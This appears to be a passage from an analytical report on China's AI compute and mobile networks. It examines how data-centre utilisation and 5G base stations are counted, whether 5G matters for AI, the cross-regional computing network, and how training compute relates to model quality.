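### The cluster with 100,000 cards

In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon exhibited its Dawning 8000 in Shanghai, which China Daily describes as the first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 cards. That is nearly as many as Horinger's 113,000 chips, but a similar count does not necessarily mean that the two have equal computing power.

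However, the newspaper does not give the cards' speed or model. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e, one of Cambricon's chips about 0.26, and one from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, about 0.13. At those rates, 100,000 cards could amount to between 13,000 and 77,000 H100e. Sugon's cluster would be close to Horinger in computing power at the top of that range and near 1% of Colossus 2 at the bottom.

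Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows more convincingly than the exhibit that Chinese hardware can work together on a large scale. Meituan's cluster had half as many chips as the exhibit, but the company trained a model on it and published the result.

### What the 71.4% measures

The formula assumes that the chips are in use, and for a while many Chinese chips apparently were not. In 2024, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cited Chinese investigations that attributed the idle capacity to overbuilding, a lack of skills and inflated demand forecasts. In March 2025, AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reported that the AI chip rental market had collapsed.

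AIwire, Tom's Hardware and EMARKETER all summarized one investigation by MIT Technology Review, which took the 80% figure from Chinese news outlets, so there is less evidence for it than the number of articles suggests. The figure is also a maximum ("up to") and applies only to new capacity.

Fifteen months later, MIIT put the utilization rate of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%. Xinhua did not define the rate, and it could refer to several quite different things. In the example below, only the first percentage is real:

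| What "utilization" could mean | Assumption | Share of full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Racks occupied | MIIT's figure | 71.4% |
| Chips rented | Customers rent 60% of the installed chips | 43% |
| Chips at work | Rented chips are running half the time | 21% |
| Arithmetic done | Working chips achieve 30% of their rating | 6% |

MIIT's figure of 71.4% can't have the last meaning, because the average data centre can't be outperforming a carefully tuned training run on Huawei's chips, which achieved 30%. CCTV's translation suggests that the figure measures occupied racks, as Epoch AI's similar figure of 76% for the Horinger area does.

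If the rate measures racks, it is consistent with the reports of idle data centres. Installing servers raises the rate before any customer uses them. The rate also covers ordinary servers, which may have been in use throughout. Four fifths of new AI capacity could therefore have been unused in 2025 while most of the country's racks were full.

Other evidence suggests that demand has recovered. Dong Longfei of Moore Threads told China Daily in July 2026 that computing power was in short supply. Two months later, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Both companies sell chips and so have a reason to exaggerate demand, but Huawei's account is more credible because it is forgoing foreign sales.

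Old data centres can sit idle even when new chips are scarce, because a developer who wants 10,000 modern chips in one place has little use for 500 older ones in a provincial town. Sixth Tone compares the idle sites to "dark fiber", cable that companies laid before anyone needed it, and suggests refitting them for local start-ups. It mentions a new data centre in Zhengzhou that reportedly gave local technology firms free computing vouchers. Such vouchers would raise the share of chips in use without showing that anyone would pay to use them. Paid chip-hours would measure demand better than occupied racks, and data centres that rent out chips already need to record those hours to bill their customers.

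## How 5G networks are counted and compared

Numerical precision has no bearing on a count of base stations, but operators and governments disagree about what one base station is. MIIT's figures since the end of 2025 are:

| End of month | 5G base stations (million) | 5G subscriptions (billion) | All mobile subscriptions (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4.838 | 1.204 | 1.827 |
| July 2026 | 5.15 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
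| August 2026 | 5.195 | 1.311 | 1.849 |
| October 2026 | 5.281 | 1.326 | 1.854 |

The December figures come from Xinhua's *China's 5G base stations top 4.83 million by end of 2025* (2026), which also gives 34.4 stations per 10,000 people. The July figures come from Xinhua's *China's 5G mobile subscriptions top 70 pct of total* (2026), and the August figures come from 周. The latest figures come from 赵's *工信部：10月户均流量25.28GB创新高* (2026).

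Construction has slowed. Operators added 443,000 base stations in the first ten months of 2026, a pace of about 530,000 a year. Up to mid-2023 they averaged about 750,000 a year, according to the trade news site Mobile World Live (2024).

China has 1.854 billion mobile subscriptions, about 450 million more than its population, because the glossary of China's statistical yearbook defines mobile users as registered numbers, including prepaid and data-only cards. 5G accounts for 71.6% of subscriptions, but the share of people who use it could be higher or lower.

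### Sites, base stations and radio units

A cell site is a place, such as a mast or a rooftop. At the site, an operator installs a baseband unit, which processes signals, and connects it to radio units, which send and receive them. Remy Pascal of the research firm Omdia told Mobile World Live that a base station typically has one baseband unit and three radio units. The three usually face different directions to cover a full circle.

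Suppose a town has 100 masts. Operator A has a 5G base station on every mast, Operator B has one on 60 of them, and every station has three radio units:

| What the town counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cell sites | 100 masts | 100 |
| Base stations | 100 + 60 | 160 |
| Radio units | 160 × 3 | 480 |

All three totals are correct, but a country that reports radio units would look almost five times as well equipped as an identical country that reports sites.

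Base stations that operators share can be counted twice. If Operator B scraps its equipment and uses A's, the town has 100 base stations, but the two companies' reports add up to 200 if both list the shared ones. China Telecom and China Unicom share more than 1.54 million 5G stations, according to AASTOCKS's *China Telecom, Unicom Share 1.54M+ 5G Base Stations, Saving USD56.5B in Investment* (2026). China Mobile reported over 2.77 million of its own at the end of 2025. The three companies' combined total is 4.31 million if the shared stations are counted once and 5.85 million if they are counted twice, which is a million more than MIIT's total for that date.

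MIIT therefore doesn't appear to count shared stations twice. Its total is still about half a million higher than 4.31 million, and low-frequency stations may account for the difference. China Telecom had about 790,000 of these in mid-2024 and listed them separately from its shared 5G stations, according to TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half*.

Some analysts count "logical sites" instead, but they use the term in two ways. The telecoms blog 3G4G gives a world total of 7 million physical sites and 10 million logical ones. The logical total is higher because several operators often share a mast. A Huawei representative treated each frequency band as a logical site, so a China Unicom site with four bands counted as four.

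### What MIIT appears to count

Pascal says that MIIT counts radio units. The ministry's own definition of a base station is hard to find. The yearbook glossary defines a broadband port but has no entry for a base station. *关键任务指标*, an official list of 5G targets, defines "5G base stations per 10,000 people" as the average number of 5G base stations for every 10,000 people, without specifying what counts as a base station.

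MIIT's count can be checked against figures from China Tower, which rents space on its masts to the operators. China Tower's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists 2.172 million tower sites in June 2026 and 3.565 million tenancies, meaning one operator's presence at one site. An announcement by the GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' global association, puts the company's base stations at 5.6 million. MIIT's total for all generations of mobile technology is about 13 million, since the 5.281 million 5G stations are 40.6% of it. Operators also have equipment away from China Tower's masts, especially indoors, but this would explain the whole gap only if it made up more than half of the country's stations. MIIT more likely counts a smaller unit as a station.

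The number of 5G stations rose by 316,000 in the first seven months of 2026, but in the first six months China Tower gained only 23,000 sites and its tenancies fell by 2,000. Operators were apparently adding most of the new stations where they already had equipment, which improves capacity but may not extend coverage much.

If Pascal is right and every station has three radio units, China's 5.281 million amount to about 1.76 million complete base stations. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because small indoor stations can have only one.

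The newer radio units are also cheaper and simpler on average. Mobile World Live reports that China first installed mostly "massive MIMO" units, which use many small antennas to serve many phones at once, and later added more traditional units for low frequencies such as 700 MHz. This shift helps explain how China Mobile added 351,000 stations in the first half of 2024 while cutting its capital spending by 21%. A low-frequency unit reaches further but carries less data, so the network's capacity has probably grown more slowly than its station count.

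### ITIF's criticism in 2020

In 2020, American officials warned that China was winning a race to build 5G. *The Great 5G Race*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attributed much of the alarm to misread statistics. American operators usually counted sites, while Chinese operators counted base stations and sometimes counted each frequency band separately.

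ITIF tried to correct the count by taking the 600,000 5G stations China expected to have by the end of that year and dividing by three, the number of main operators. This gave 200,000 sites, or one for every 7,000 people. American operators had added 46,000 sites in 2019, or one for every 7,100 people, so ITIF called the two countries about even.

That comparison was weak even then, because it counted all of China's 5G sites but only a single year of American additions, which were "5G-ready" and so not necessarily transmitting 5G. It is also out of date, since the same division by three now gives China one site for every 800 people.

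ITIF's criticism of subscriber figures was stronger. In September 2020, China Mobile and China Telecom reported 150 million "5G package customers", but manufacturers had shipped only 94 million 5G devices nationwide. At least 56 million customers were therefore paying for 5G without a device that could use it. Operators had also listed 9 million 5G users in October 2019, a month before the service began. ITIF suspected operators of deliberately inflating the figures under political pressure. However, its best example is mainly a matter of definition, since China Mobile openly said it counted anyone on a 5G plan.

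Officials have since tightened the definition of a 5G user. An earlier list of targets, *5G 应用发展主要指标*, defined 5G users as individuals who use the 5G network. The newer *关键任务指标* requires usage records in the billing system and actual use of 5G network resources.

China Mobile's figures show the change. The company had 722 million "5G package subscribers" in mid-2023, according to The Standard's *China Mobile hails hard earned 76b yuan*. Three years later, China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) gave 687 million "5G network customers". The network grew substantially over that period, so the lower number almost certainly reflects a stricter count. The 2026 number is 68% of the company's mobile customers, close to MIIT's national figure of 70.5% a month later, which suggests that MIIT now uses a similar definition. ITIF's objection to the subscriber figures is therefore mostly out of date,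 but its objection to the station figures still holds.

### How large China's lead is

India has about as many people as China, which makes it a useful comparison. Mobile World Live has figures for both countries on three measures:

| Measure | China | India | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations, around the start of 2024 | 3.4 million | 420,000 | 8 to 1 |
| Share of world spending on mobile radio networks, first half of 2024 | 33% | Just over 5% | About 6 to 1 |
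| Large outdoor sites, all generations | 3 million | 1 million | 3 to 1 |

The article gives a ratio of 9.5 for 5G stations, but it compares China's count for August with India's for January. China had about 600,000 fewer stations at the start of the year. The ratio for sites understates China's lead in 5G because it includes all Indian masts with only older equipment. China probably had between three and eight times as many 5G sites as India, and India has built more since.

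Indian figures have the same weakness as Chinese ones. Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest operators, reported about 947,000 "broadband base stations", which Pascal thinks are probably radio units. The estimate of total sites in India supports this, because one operator is unlikely to have almost as many sites as the whole country.

China's network is by far the largest in the world even after these corrections. Research firms told Mobile World Live that China had about a third of the world's large outdoor sites and a slightly higher share of those with 5G. China also had about 45% of the world's 5G connections at the end of 2025, if MIIT's count of 1.204 billion is comparable with the world total of 2.7 billion in *The State of 5G 2026* (Amaya and Bahia, 2026). China has about 17% of the world's people, so its network is also large for its population, though by a much smaller margin than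 a count of five million stations suggests.

### Stations per person and per area

Dividing the station counts by population or land area makes countries of different sizes easier to compare. Around the start of 2024, the figures in Mobile World Live work out as follows:

| Country | 5G stations per 100,000 people | 5G stations per 100 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| China | 240 | 35 |
| Japan | 140 | 45 |
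| India | 30 | 13 |

China had more 5G base stations per person than Japan but fewer per unit of area. Neither ranking is more correct. Large parts of western China are almost empty, so the per-area average understates the network's density where people live. Japan's population is denser, so one station can serve more people.

Per-capita figures still depend on what each country counts as a base station. Amaya and Bahia give China around 340 "sites" per 100,000 people, which almost exactly matches MIIT's 34.4 base stations per 10,000, so they appear to have used the ministry's count and called the base stations sites. For the developed markets of Asia and the Pacific, they give an average of 460 base stations per 100,000. Japan, presumably the largest of these markets, had only about 140 two years earlier. Either Japan has built extremely fast or some of its neighbours count much smaller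 units.

### Coverage, use and speed

The share of people who live within reach of a 5G signal avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how many pieces of equipment provide the signal. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has collected this figure since 2022 under an agreed definition, set out in its *5G / IMT-2020 Indicators*. Amaya and Bahia put it at more than 90% in China and 99% in Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Nordic countries and developed Asia-Pacific markets.

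Chinese officials more often say that 5G covers every town and over 95% of administrative villages. The village percentage counts small and large villages equally, and a village can presumably qualify even if some of its houses have no signal.

Coverage shows where people could use 5G, but not how much they use it. The share of mobile data that travels over 5G is a better measure of use, and a customer with a 5G plan and a 4G phone adds nothing to this share. Both official lists of targets include it, so the operators must be able to measure it. But MIIT's October statement gives only the total for all mobile data, 377.7 billion gigabytes in ten months. Adding the 5G share to the ministry's monthly statement would tell outsiders more about use than the number of subscriptions does.

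China's clearest technical lead is in standalone 5G, which has its own core network, the central system that manages connections and routes data. Many operators launched 5G on top of their 4G core because that was quicker. Amaya and Bahia found that about 80% of Chinese 5G tests ran on standalone networks, compared with 32% in the United States. Only six of the 46 markets they studied exceeded 10%. The data come from people who ran Ookla's Speedtest on their phones, who may not be typical, but the gap between China and the United States is too wide for that to matter much.

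Standalone 5G networks improve the slowest downloads the most. Across the markets in the study, the slowest tenth of downloads ran at 35 megabits per second or less on older, non-standalone 5G, and at up to almost 140 on standalone networks. Some of the difference may come from other equipment and frequencies that standalone operators tend to have.

Speed also depends on how much radio spectrum operators have. Mid-band frequencies, roughly 1 to 7 GHz, are a compromise between the long reach of low frequencies and the high capacity of very high ones. According to ITIF, China used only mid-band spectrum for 5G in 2020, while American operators concentrated on high-band, which is faster but has a short range. *The State of 5G 2024* (Amaya and Bahia, 2024) attributes much of the improvement in users' experience to mid-band frequencies around 3.5 GHz, which suggests that China's early choice was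 good.

In the 2026 study, measured download speeds in the small Gulf states of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were almost five times the average for the other markets, which included China. Upload speeds were more than twice the average.

### The GSMA index

GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' association, combines measures like these into a 5G Connectivity Index. The top scores for the end of 2025, out of 100, were:

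| Rank | Market | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kuwait | 76 |
| 2–4 | United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Finland | 72 |
| 5 | China | 70 |
| 6–8 | United States, South Korea, Denmark | 69 |

Infrastructure and services each count for half of the score under the weights that Amaya and Bahia published in 2024. China came first in infrastructure, and the United States came second in services, behind Kuwait. A modest shift in weight towards services could therefore reverse China's one-point lead over the United States.

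The index does not measure the total size of a country's network, so it does not show how many people or machines the country can connect. Kuwait, with about five million people, is smaller than many Chinese cities but ranks first because its residents have fast, affordable 5G almost everywhere.

The weights of the individual measures are also open to question:

| Measure | Share of the total score in 2024 |
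|---|---|
| 5G base stations per person | 9% |
| Growth in operators' revenue | 4.5% |
| Use of 5G for home broadband | 4% |
| Mid-band spectrum | 2.25% |

Revenue growth counts for twice as much as mid-band spectrum in the score. That makes sense for an association of operators, but higher revenue can just reflect higher prices. Home broadband over 5G is most useful where fibre is scarce, which partly explains its success in the Gulf. China has 267 million gigabit broadband subscriptions, so many of its households have little reason to want 5G home broadband, and the country may score lower because its fibre is good.

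The doubt about base stations has a limited effect on China's score. If GSMA Intelligence cut China's station count to a third and left every other country's alone, China would lose at most about 6 points under the 2024 weights, falling to 64, level with Australia and the Netherlands. A consistent count would have a smaller effect, because other countries' figures would fall too.

China ranked ninth in the first edition, which covered 2023, with 55 points, and has climbed since. Some of that rise reflects new construction and wider use, but the index also changed. The 2026 edition added measures of connected devices, a simplified kind of 5G for sensors and cameras, and 5G-Advanced, an upgrade to the standard. China is among the leaders in all three.

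## What mobile and fibre networks contribute to AI

An AI system uses three kinds of network. Short cables connect the chips inside a training cluster, and long-distance fibre connects data centres to cities and to each other. A mobile or fixed link then connects users to the fibre, and this is the only one of the three that 5G can provide.

An H100 chip can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, while a chatbot's 300-token answer is about 1.5 kilobytes of text. Mobile networks play no part in training a language model, so 5G can contribute only through how people and machines use the finished model.

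### Two time budgets

5G has a shorter delay than 4G, but whether that matters depends on how long the rest of the task takes. The examples below assume a radio round trip takes roughly 40 milliseconds on 4G and 15 on 5G, but real networks vary.

China Mobile's branch in Hubei province advertises a fibre delay of 1 millisecond within a city and 10 milliseconds between Wuhan, the provincial capital, and China's eight national computing hubs, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). The 10 milliseconds must be one way, because one of the hubs is in Inner Mongolia, about 1,100 kilometres from Wuhan, and light in fibre would need 11 milliseconds for the round trip even along a straight line.

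Take a chatbot that needs half a second to start its answer and then writes 300 tokens at 50 per second:

| Step (milliseconds) | 4G | 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link, both ways | 40 | 15 |
| Fibre to a distant hub and back | 20 | 20 |
| Model starts its answer | 500 | 500 |
| Model writes 300 tokens | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| **Total** | **6,560** | **6,535** |

5G makes the answer 0.4% faster, which nobody would notice. A faster chip or a smaller model would help far more.

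Now take a warehouse cart that moves at 2 metres per second and uses a camera to avoid people. It must react before it has travelled 20 centimetres, which gives it 100 milliseconds. Each image is 100 kilobytes, and the cart can upload 10 megabits per second on 4G or 50 on 5G. The chip on board the cart is half as fast as the one in the data centre:

| Step (milliseconds) | 4G, distant hub | 5G, distant hub | 5G, server in the same city | Chip in the cart |
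|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link, both ways | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Uploading the image | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Fibre, both ways | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Model reads the image | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **160** | **71** | **53** | **40** |
| **Distance travelled** | **32 cm** | **14 cm** | **11 cm** | **8 cm** |

Here 5G changes the result, mostly because uploads are faster. But the chip in the cart is faster still and keeps working when the signal drops, and fixed equipment, such as a camera above a production line, can use a cable. 5G is therefore the best choice only when the machine moves, has to react within a fraction of a second, and needs a model too large or power-hungry to carry.

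Published examples of AI over Chinese networks mostly fall outside that set. Wang and Wu describe a hospital in Jingzhou where an AI system gives a first reading of a CT scan in under 10 seconds, and they attribute the speed to the network. Yet the round trip to a distant hub would take only 0.2% of that time. Bandwidth could matter more, since a 300-megabyte scan takes 24 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second and 2.4 seconds at a gigabit per second. But a hospital can get gigabit speeds from fibre.

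Xinhua reports a better case for mobile networks, in which a customs officer in Hangzhou wore camera glasses that sent a picture of a package to a remote model. The model identified a suspected controlled drug. An officer who walks around needs a wireless link, but the answer took a few seconds, so 4G or Wi-Fi would probably have worked as well.

### The case for 5G as an AI indicator

One argument for using 5G as an AI indicator is its use in industry. Amaya and Bahia note that standalone 5G lets a factory run a private network or reserve part of a public one, and that it can guarantee short delays, which older 5G mostly can't. China leads the large economies in standalone 5G. Amaya and Bahia also found that mobile revenues have stayed almost flat in most markets since 5G arrived, with exceptions in China, the Gulf states and the United States. They attribute these exceptions partly to companies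 going digital and partly to speed-based pricing and home broadband. Some Chinese firms therefore probably pay for industrial 5G, but this doesn't show how many use it for AI. MIIT's statement that 5G has reached all 97 major categories of the economy adds little evidence, because a category could qualify with a handful of users.

China had connected many devices before 5G was widespread, which weakens a second argument, that 5G helps AI by connecting the sensors and machines that supply it with data. CAICT counted more than 1.08 billion mobile connections for devices such as meters and trackers in 2020, when its 5G coverage rate was 13%. Phones accounted for 94.7% of mobile data that year, leaving about 5% for other devices. Language models learn mainly from text, which developers can collect over fibre. Video from cars and robots is a more promising source for models that control machines,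 but a car can upload its recordings overnight from a garage.

CAICT justified including 5G in its index by pointing to edge computing, which puts servers close to users. China Mobile's Hubei branch has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction. In the warehouse example, using a server in the same city saved 18 milliseconds compared with a distant hub, but the cart met its time limit with either. Saving bandwidth is a stronger reason to build at the edge. A hundred cameras at 10 megabits per second each produce a gigabit of video every second, and a local server can discard nearly all of it.

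Edge computing doesn't require 5G, though, so a count of base stations can miss edge projects. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that a company built a satellite receiving station beside the Lichuan AI Computing Center, in the mountains of Hubei, so that images could be processed next door.

The most substantial link between China's mobile networks and AI is that the mobile operators also build data centres. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is about a fifth of the 34 gigawatts implied by all the standard racks in China at the end of 2025, although some of the contracted capacity may not be built yet. *畅通算力网跨域调度关键卡点* (丰, 2026) reports that the computing platform of China Telecom's cloud business connects more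 than 91 EFLOPS, some of it belonging to other companies.

The operators' 5G customers help to pay for these data centres, and the operators' fibre connects the centres to each other. But the number of base stations is a poor measure of this contribution, because an operator that spends less on masts can spend more on chips. It is better to measure the operators' computing capacity directly.

### A correlation of 0.92

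CAICT's 2021 white paper includes monthly mobile traffic in its index on the grounds that traffic and computing power are significantly correlated. As evidence, a footnote cites a correlation coefficient of 0.92 between mobile internet traffic and the size of the data-centre market, taken from an unnamed industry report.

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that there is no such pattern, so 0.92 is high. But nearly any two quantities that grow over the same years have a high correlation. Here is an imaginary country:

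| Year | Mobile traffic | Change | Data-centre market | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 14 | +4 | 11 | +1 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 | 14 | +3 |
| 4 | 20 | +4 | 15 | +1 |
| 5 | 22 | +2 | 18 | +3 |

The correlation between traffic and the market is 0.96, higher than CAICT's 0.92. Yet the market grew least in the years when traffic grew most, and the correlation between the yearly changes is −1. CAICT doesn't say in its footnote whether its correlation is across years, provinces or countries. If it is across years, it may reflect little more than the growth of the Chinese internet.

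Comparing places would have a similar problem, because rich and populous places have more mobile traffic and more computers. The two also don't always go together. In CAICT's provincial rankings, Beijing came first in computing power but thirteenth in "application", a score that combines mobile traffic with the digitalization of industry. Shanghai came third and eleventh. CAICT explains that both cities do computing for other provinces. This makes a province's mobile traffic a poor guide to how many servers it has.

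The correlation also predates the boom in chatbots, and it concerns the whole data-centre market, most of which then had nothing to do with large AI models. Video takes up a lot of mobile traffic and text takes up very little. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. At about five bytes per token, that is:

> 140 trillion × 5 bytes = 700,000 gigabytes a day
>
> 377.7 billion gigabytes of mobile data in ten months ≈ 1.24 billion gigabytes a day
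>
> 700,000 ÷ 1.24 billion ≈ 0.06%

Even if every token had travelled over a mobile network, AI text would have made up less than a thousandth of the traffic. Images, video and technical overhead would raise the share, and token use has grown since March. But if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be below 1%, so AI use could double without visibly affecting mobile traffic.

China's intelligent computing power has grown much faster than its mobile traffic. At its 2026 pace, mobile traffic will be about 2.7 times its 2020 level, a rise over six years. The official figure for intelligent computing power grew 3.3-fold in the 15 months to September 2026. Some of that growth probably came from counting existing data centres for the first time, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

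### Countries with good 5G

5G is a weak indicator of a country's ability to build frontier models. Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Finland all score higher than China and the United States in the GSMA index. The Emirates have produced some respectable open models, but none of the four has a developer that competes with the leading American and Chinese companies.

France scores 58 and the United Kingdom 59, both below Bahrain's 64, even though France has Mistral, one of Europe's best-known model developers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

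Across all 46 markets, the index is probably related to AI capability, since the United States and China are near the top and Nigeria is last. Wealth alone could explain this, because rich countries can afford both 5G and AI research. Among rich countries, the index is almost no help in identifying which ones build frontier models.

Countries with similar 5G scores can differ widely in their use of AI. The United Arab Emirates leads the world in Microsoft's figures, with 70% of working-age people using AI. The United States scores only three points lower for 5G, but its share is 31%.

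### East Data, West Computing

Fibre is more relevant than 5G to China's AI capability because it determines where the country can put its data centres. Demand for computing is concentrated in the east, where land and power are expensive. The west has cheap land, wind, sun and cool air. China had already built national schemes to move water, electricity and gas between regions, and in February 2022 it launched a fourth, for data, called "East Data, West Computing". In *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank, Hanso (2025) traces the scheme from a 2020 planning document to eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters.

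The resulting network carries data and computing tasks, not computing power itself, as 人民日报 (2026), the Chinese edition of People's Daily, points out. The comparison officials often make to a power grid is therefore misleading in one respect. A factory can use electricity from any power station without changing its machines, but a program written for Nvidia chips may not run at all in a data centre full of Huawei chips.

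To move a job to another region, someone has to do roughly the following:

1. The data centre's owner registers its chips in a standard format, so that customers can compare them with others.
2. A platform keeps track of which chips are free and what they cost.
3. The customer, or scheduling software, picks a site with the right chips and an acceptable delay.
4. The network carries the program and data there.
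5. The site runs the job, returns the result and sends a bill.

The government's construction plan for regional nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, divides this work among six systems. One assigns each resource an identifying code, and another recommends sites and routes. By September 2026, officials had approved 17 regional nodes, and more than 70 dedicated transmission channels linked the hubs with other important regions, according to China Daily.

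Distance is a small obstacle for many AI jobs. In one test, 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou reached a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily. That works out at 100 gigabits per second. At the same speed, the text Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0, about 175 terabytes at five bytes per token, would arrive in under four hours, while the training took weeks. It is therefore practical to send Chongqing's data 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang to train models with electricity from wind and solar, as CCTV News describes.

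Data centres in western China are also a practical way to answer users, since fibre added only 20 milliseconds for the chatbot described above. CCTV News reports that the cluster at Qingyang, in Gansu, handles more than a quarter of the country's tokens from "independent" large models, but it doesn't define "independent", so the share is hard to interpret. Hanso gives more modest examples, such as a system that monitors the hygiene of rice-noodle sellers in Changsha.

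The commercial obstacles look harder to remove. According to 丰, data centres still lease whole racks for long periods although customers want to pay by the token, and provinces have no established way to share the tax revenue when one sends work to another. He puts rack occupancy at about 50% in the largest cities and 10% to 20% in some smaller ones. Those rates are difficult to reconcile with the 71.4% that MIIT gave for the whole country, unless very full hubs raise the average or the two sources use different definitions.

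### What "connected" means

Officials regularly announce how much of China's AI capacity the national network has connected. The National Data Administration runs the platform behind these figures:

| End of month | Installed (EFLOPS) | Monitored (EFLOPS) | Available for scheduling (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | Not given | 110 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1,370 | Not given |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 1,450 | Not given |

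The December figures come from Global Times, the March figures from the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and the July figures from *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026).

"Connected" mostly means that the platform can monitor the chips, and 高 and 向 describe the 1,450 EFLOPS as within its monitoring scope. At the end of 2025, the platform could schedule work on only 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of what China had installed. That share may have grown since, because more than 20 companies that dispatch computing work joined the platform in August 2026. But 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) still calls it a platform for "trial and verification".

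Monitoring has also fallen behind construction. Between March and July, installed capacity rose by 570 EFLOPS but monitored capacity rose by only 80, so the monitored share dropped from about 72% to 59%. This may be because new data centres take a few months to connect.

MIIT's separate China Computing Platform has been extending its connections to all 31 provincial-level regions. 林 (2026) reports in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* that the platform is also a marketplace, with more than 10,000 registered business customers and over 2,000 products. 林 acknowledges that China has lacked a clear picture of its computing resources and that monitoring has lagged. This is striking because the article appeared in the telecommunications industry's official newspaper, and the ministry announces the national total so precisely.

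### Why connected centres are not one cluster

Suppose two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart want to train one model with 100 billion parameters. Each holds a full copy, works on half of the examples, and exchanges its corrections with the other after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that means sending 200 gigabytes each way. If the calculation takes 10 seconds per step and the link carries 100 gigabits per second:

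> 200 gigabytes × 8 = 1,600 gigabits
>
> 1,600 ÷ 100 = 16 seconds to exchange the corrections
>
> 10 + 16 = 26 seconds per step

One of the centres could process all the examples alone in 20 seconds, so joining the second centre has made training slower. Software that sends corrections while the chips are still calculating might cut the step to 16 seconds, but that is a small gain from twice as many chips.

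Liu Yunjie, who directs an experimental network spanning 40 Chinese cities, has said that the computing centres it links achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. Gizmodo's *China launches 34,175-mile AI network that acts like one massive supercomputer* repeats the figure and describes the network as suited to training large models. The same network carried the telescope data.

The claim is arithmetically possible. With a link 80 times as fast, the exchange in the example would take 0.2 seconds and efficiency would be 98%. Exchanging corrections only once every 100 steps would give about the same efficiency on the original link, but the two copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges and might learn less from each example. Without the number of chips, the size of the model and the frequency of exchange, the 98% figure is not evidence that China can train frontier models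 across several cities. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* describes a research facility for testing future network designs rather than a commercial training cluster.

Different makes of chip are a further obstacle, since developers can't easily combine them in one training run.

China's national supercomputing network links more than 30 computing centres, by 丰's count, and offers access to more than 200,000 GPUs, according to China Daily. That is about as many AI chips as xAI's Colossus had on one campus in early 2025. About 60,000 of the Chinese chips are at a single site in Zhengzhou, which leaves an average of fewer than 5,000 for each of the other centres. The network works very well for university researchers with thousands of separate jobs, and 丰 reports that it cut one month-long computation to a week.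 A company training a frontier model would be better off with the 60,000 chips in Zhengzhou than with all the others combined.

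## How well national compute predicts the quality of AI models

China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models are only months behind the leading American models. More compute tends to produce better models, but a country's total compute is a poor predictor of how much goes into any one model. This partly explains why the lag is so short.

### What more training compute buys

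A developer can use extra training compute to give a model more parameters, which let it learn more patterns, or to train it on more data. Doubling both takes four times the compute. The larger model predicts text more accurately, and models that do this better usually also write better programs and solve harder problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the value of scaling up compute as the main lesson of the past decade of AI.

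More compute improves a model, but with diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in compute removed a fifth of a model's avoidable errors, a developer that started with 100 such errors would have 80 with ten times the compute, 64 with a hundred times and 51 with a thousand times. A rival with a tenth of the developer's compute would therefore have a worse model, but with only 25% more avoidable errors.

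Among real models the pattern is much less tidy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score, and Epoch AI publishes it alongside estimates of training compute:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
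| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

GPT-5 was trained with about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher, which is consistent with the idea that more compute produces better models. But Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 and got the same score, and Alibaba tripled its training compute between the two Qwen models without improving the score. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but the Grok 3 comparison doesn't depend on them. If training compute predicts the quality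 of a single model this loosely, a country's total compute must be an even weaker predictor.

### One training run and a country's total

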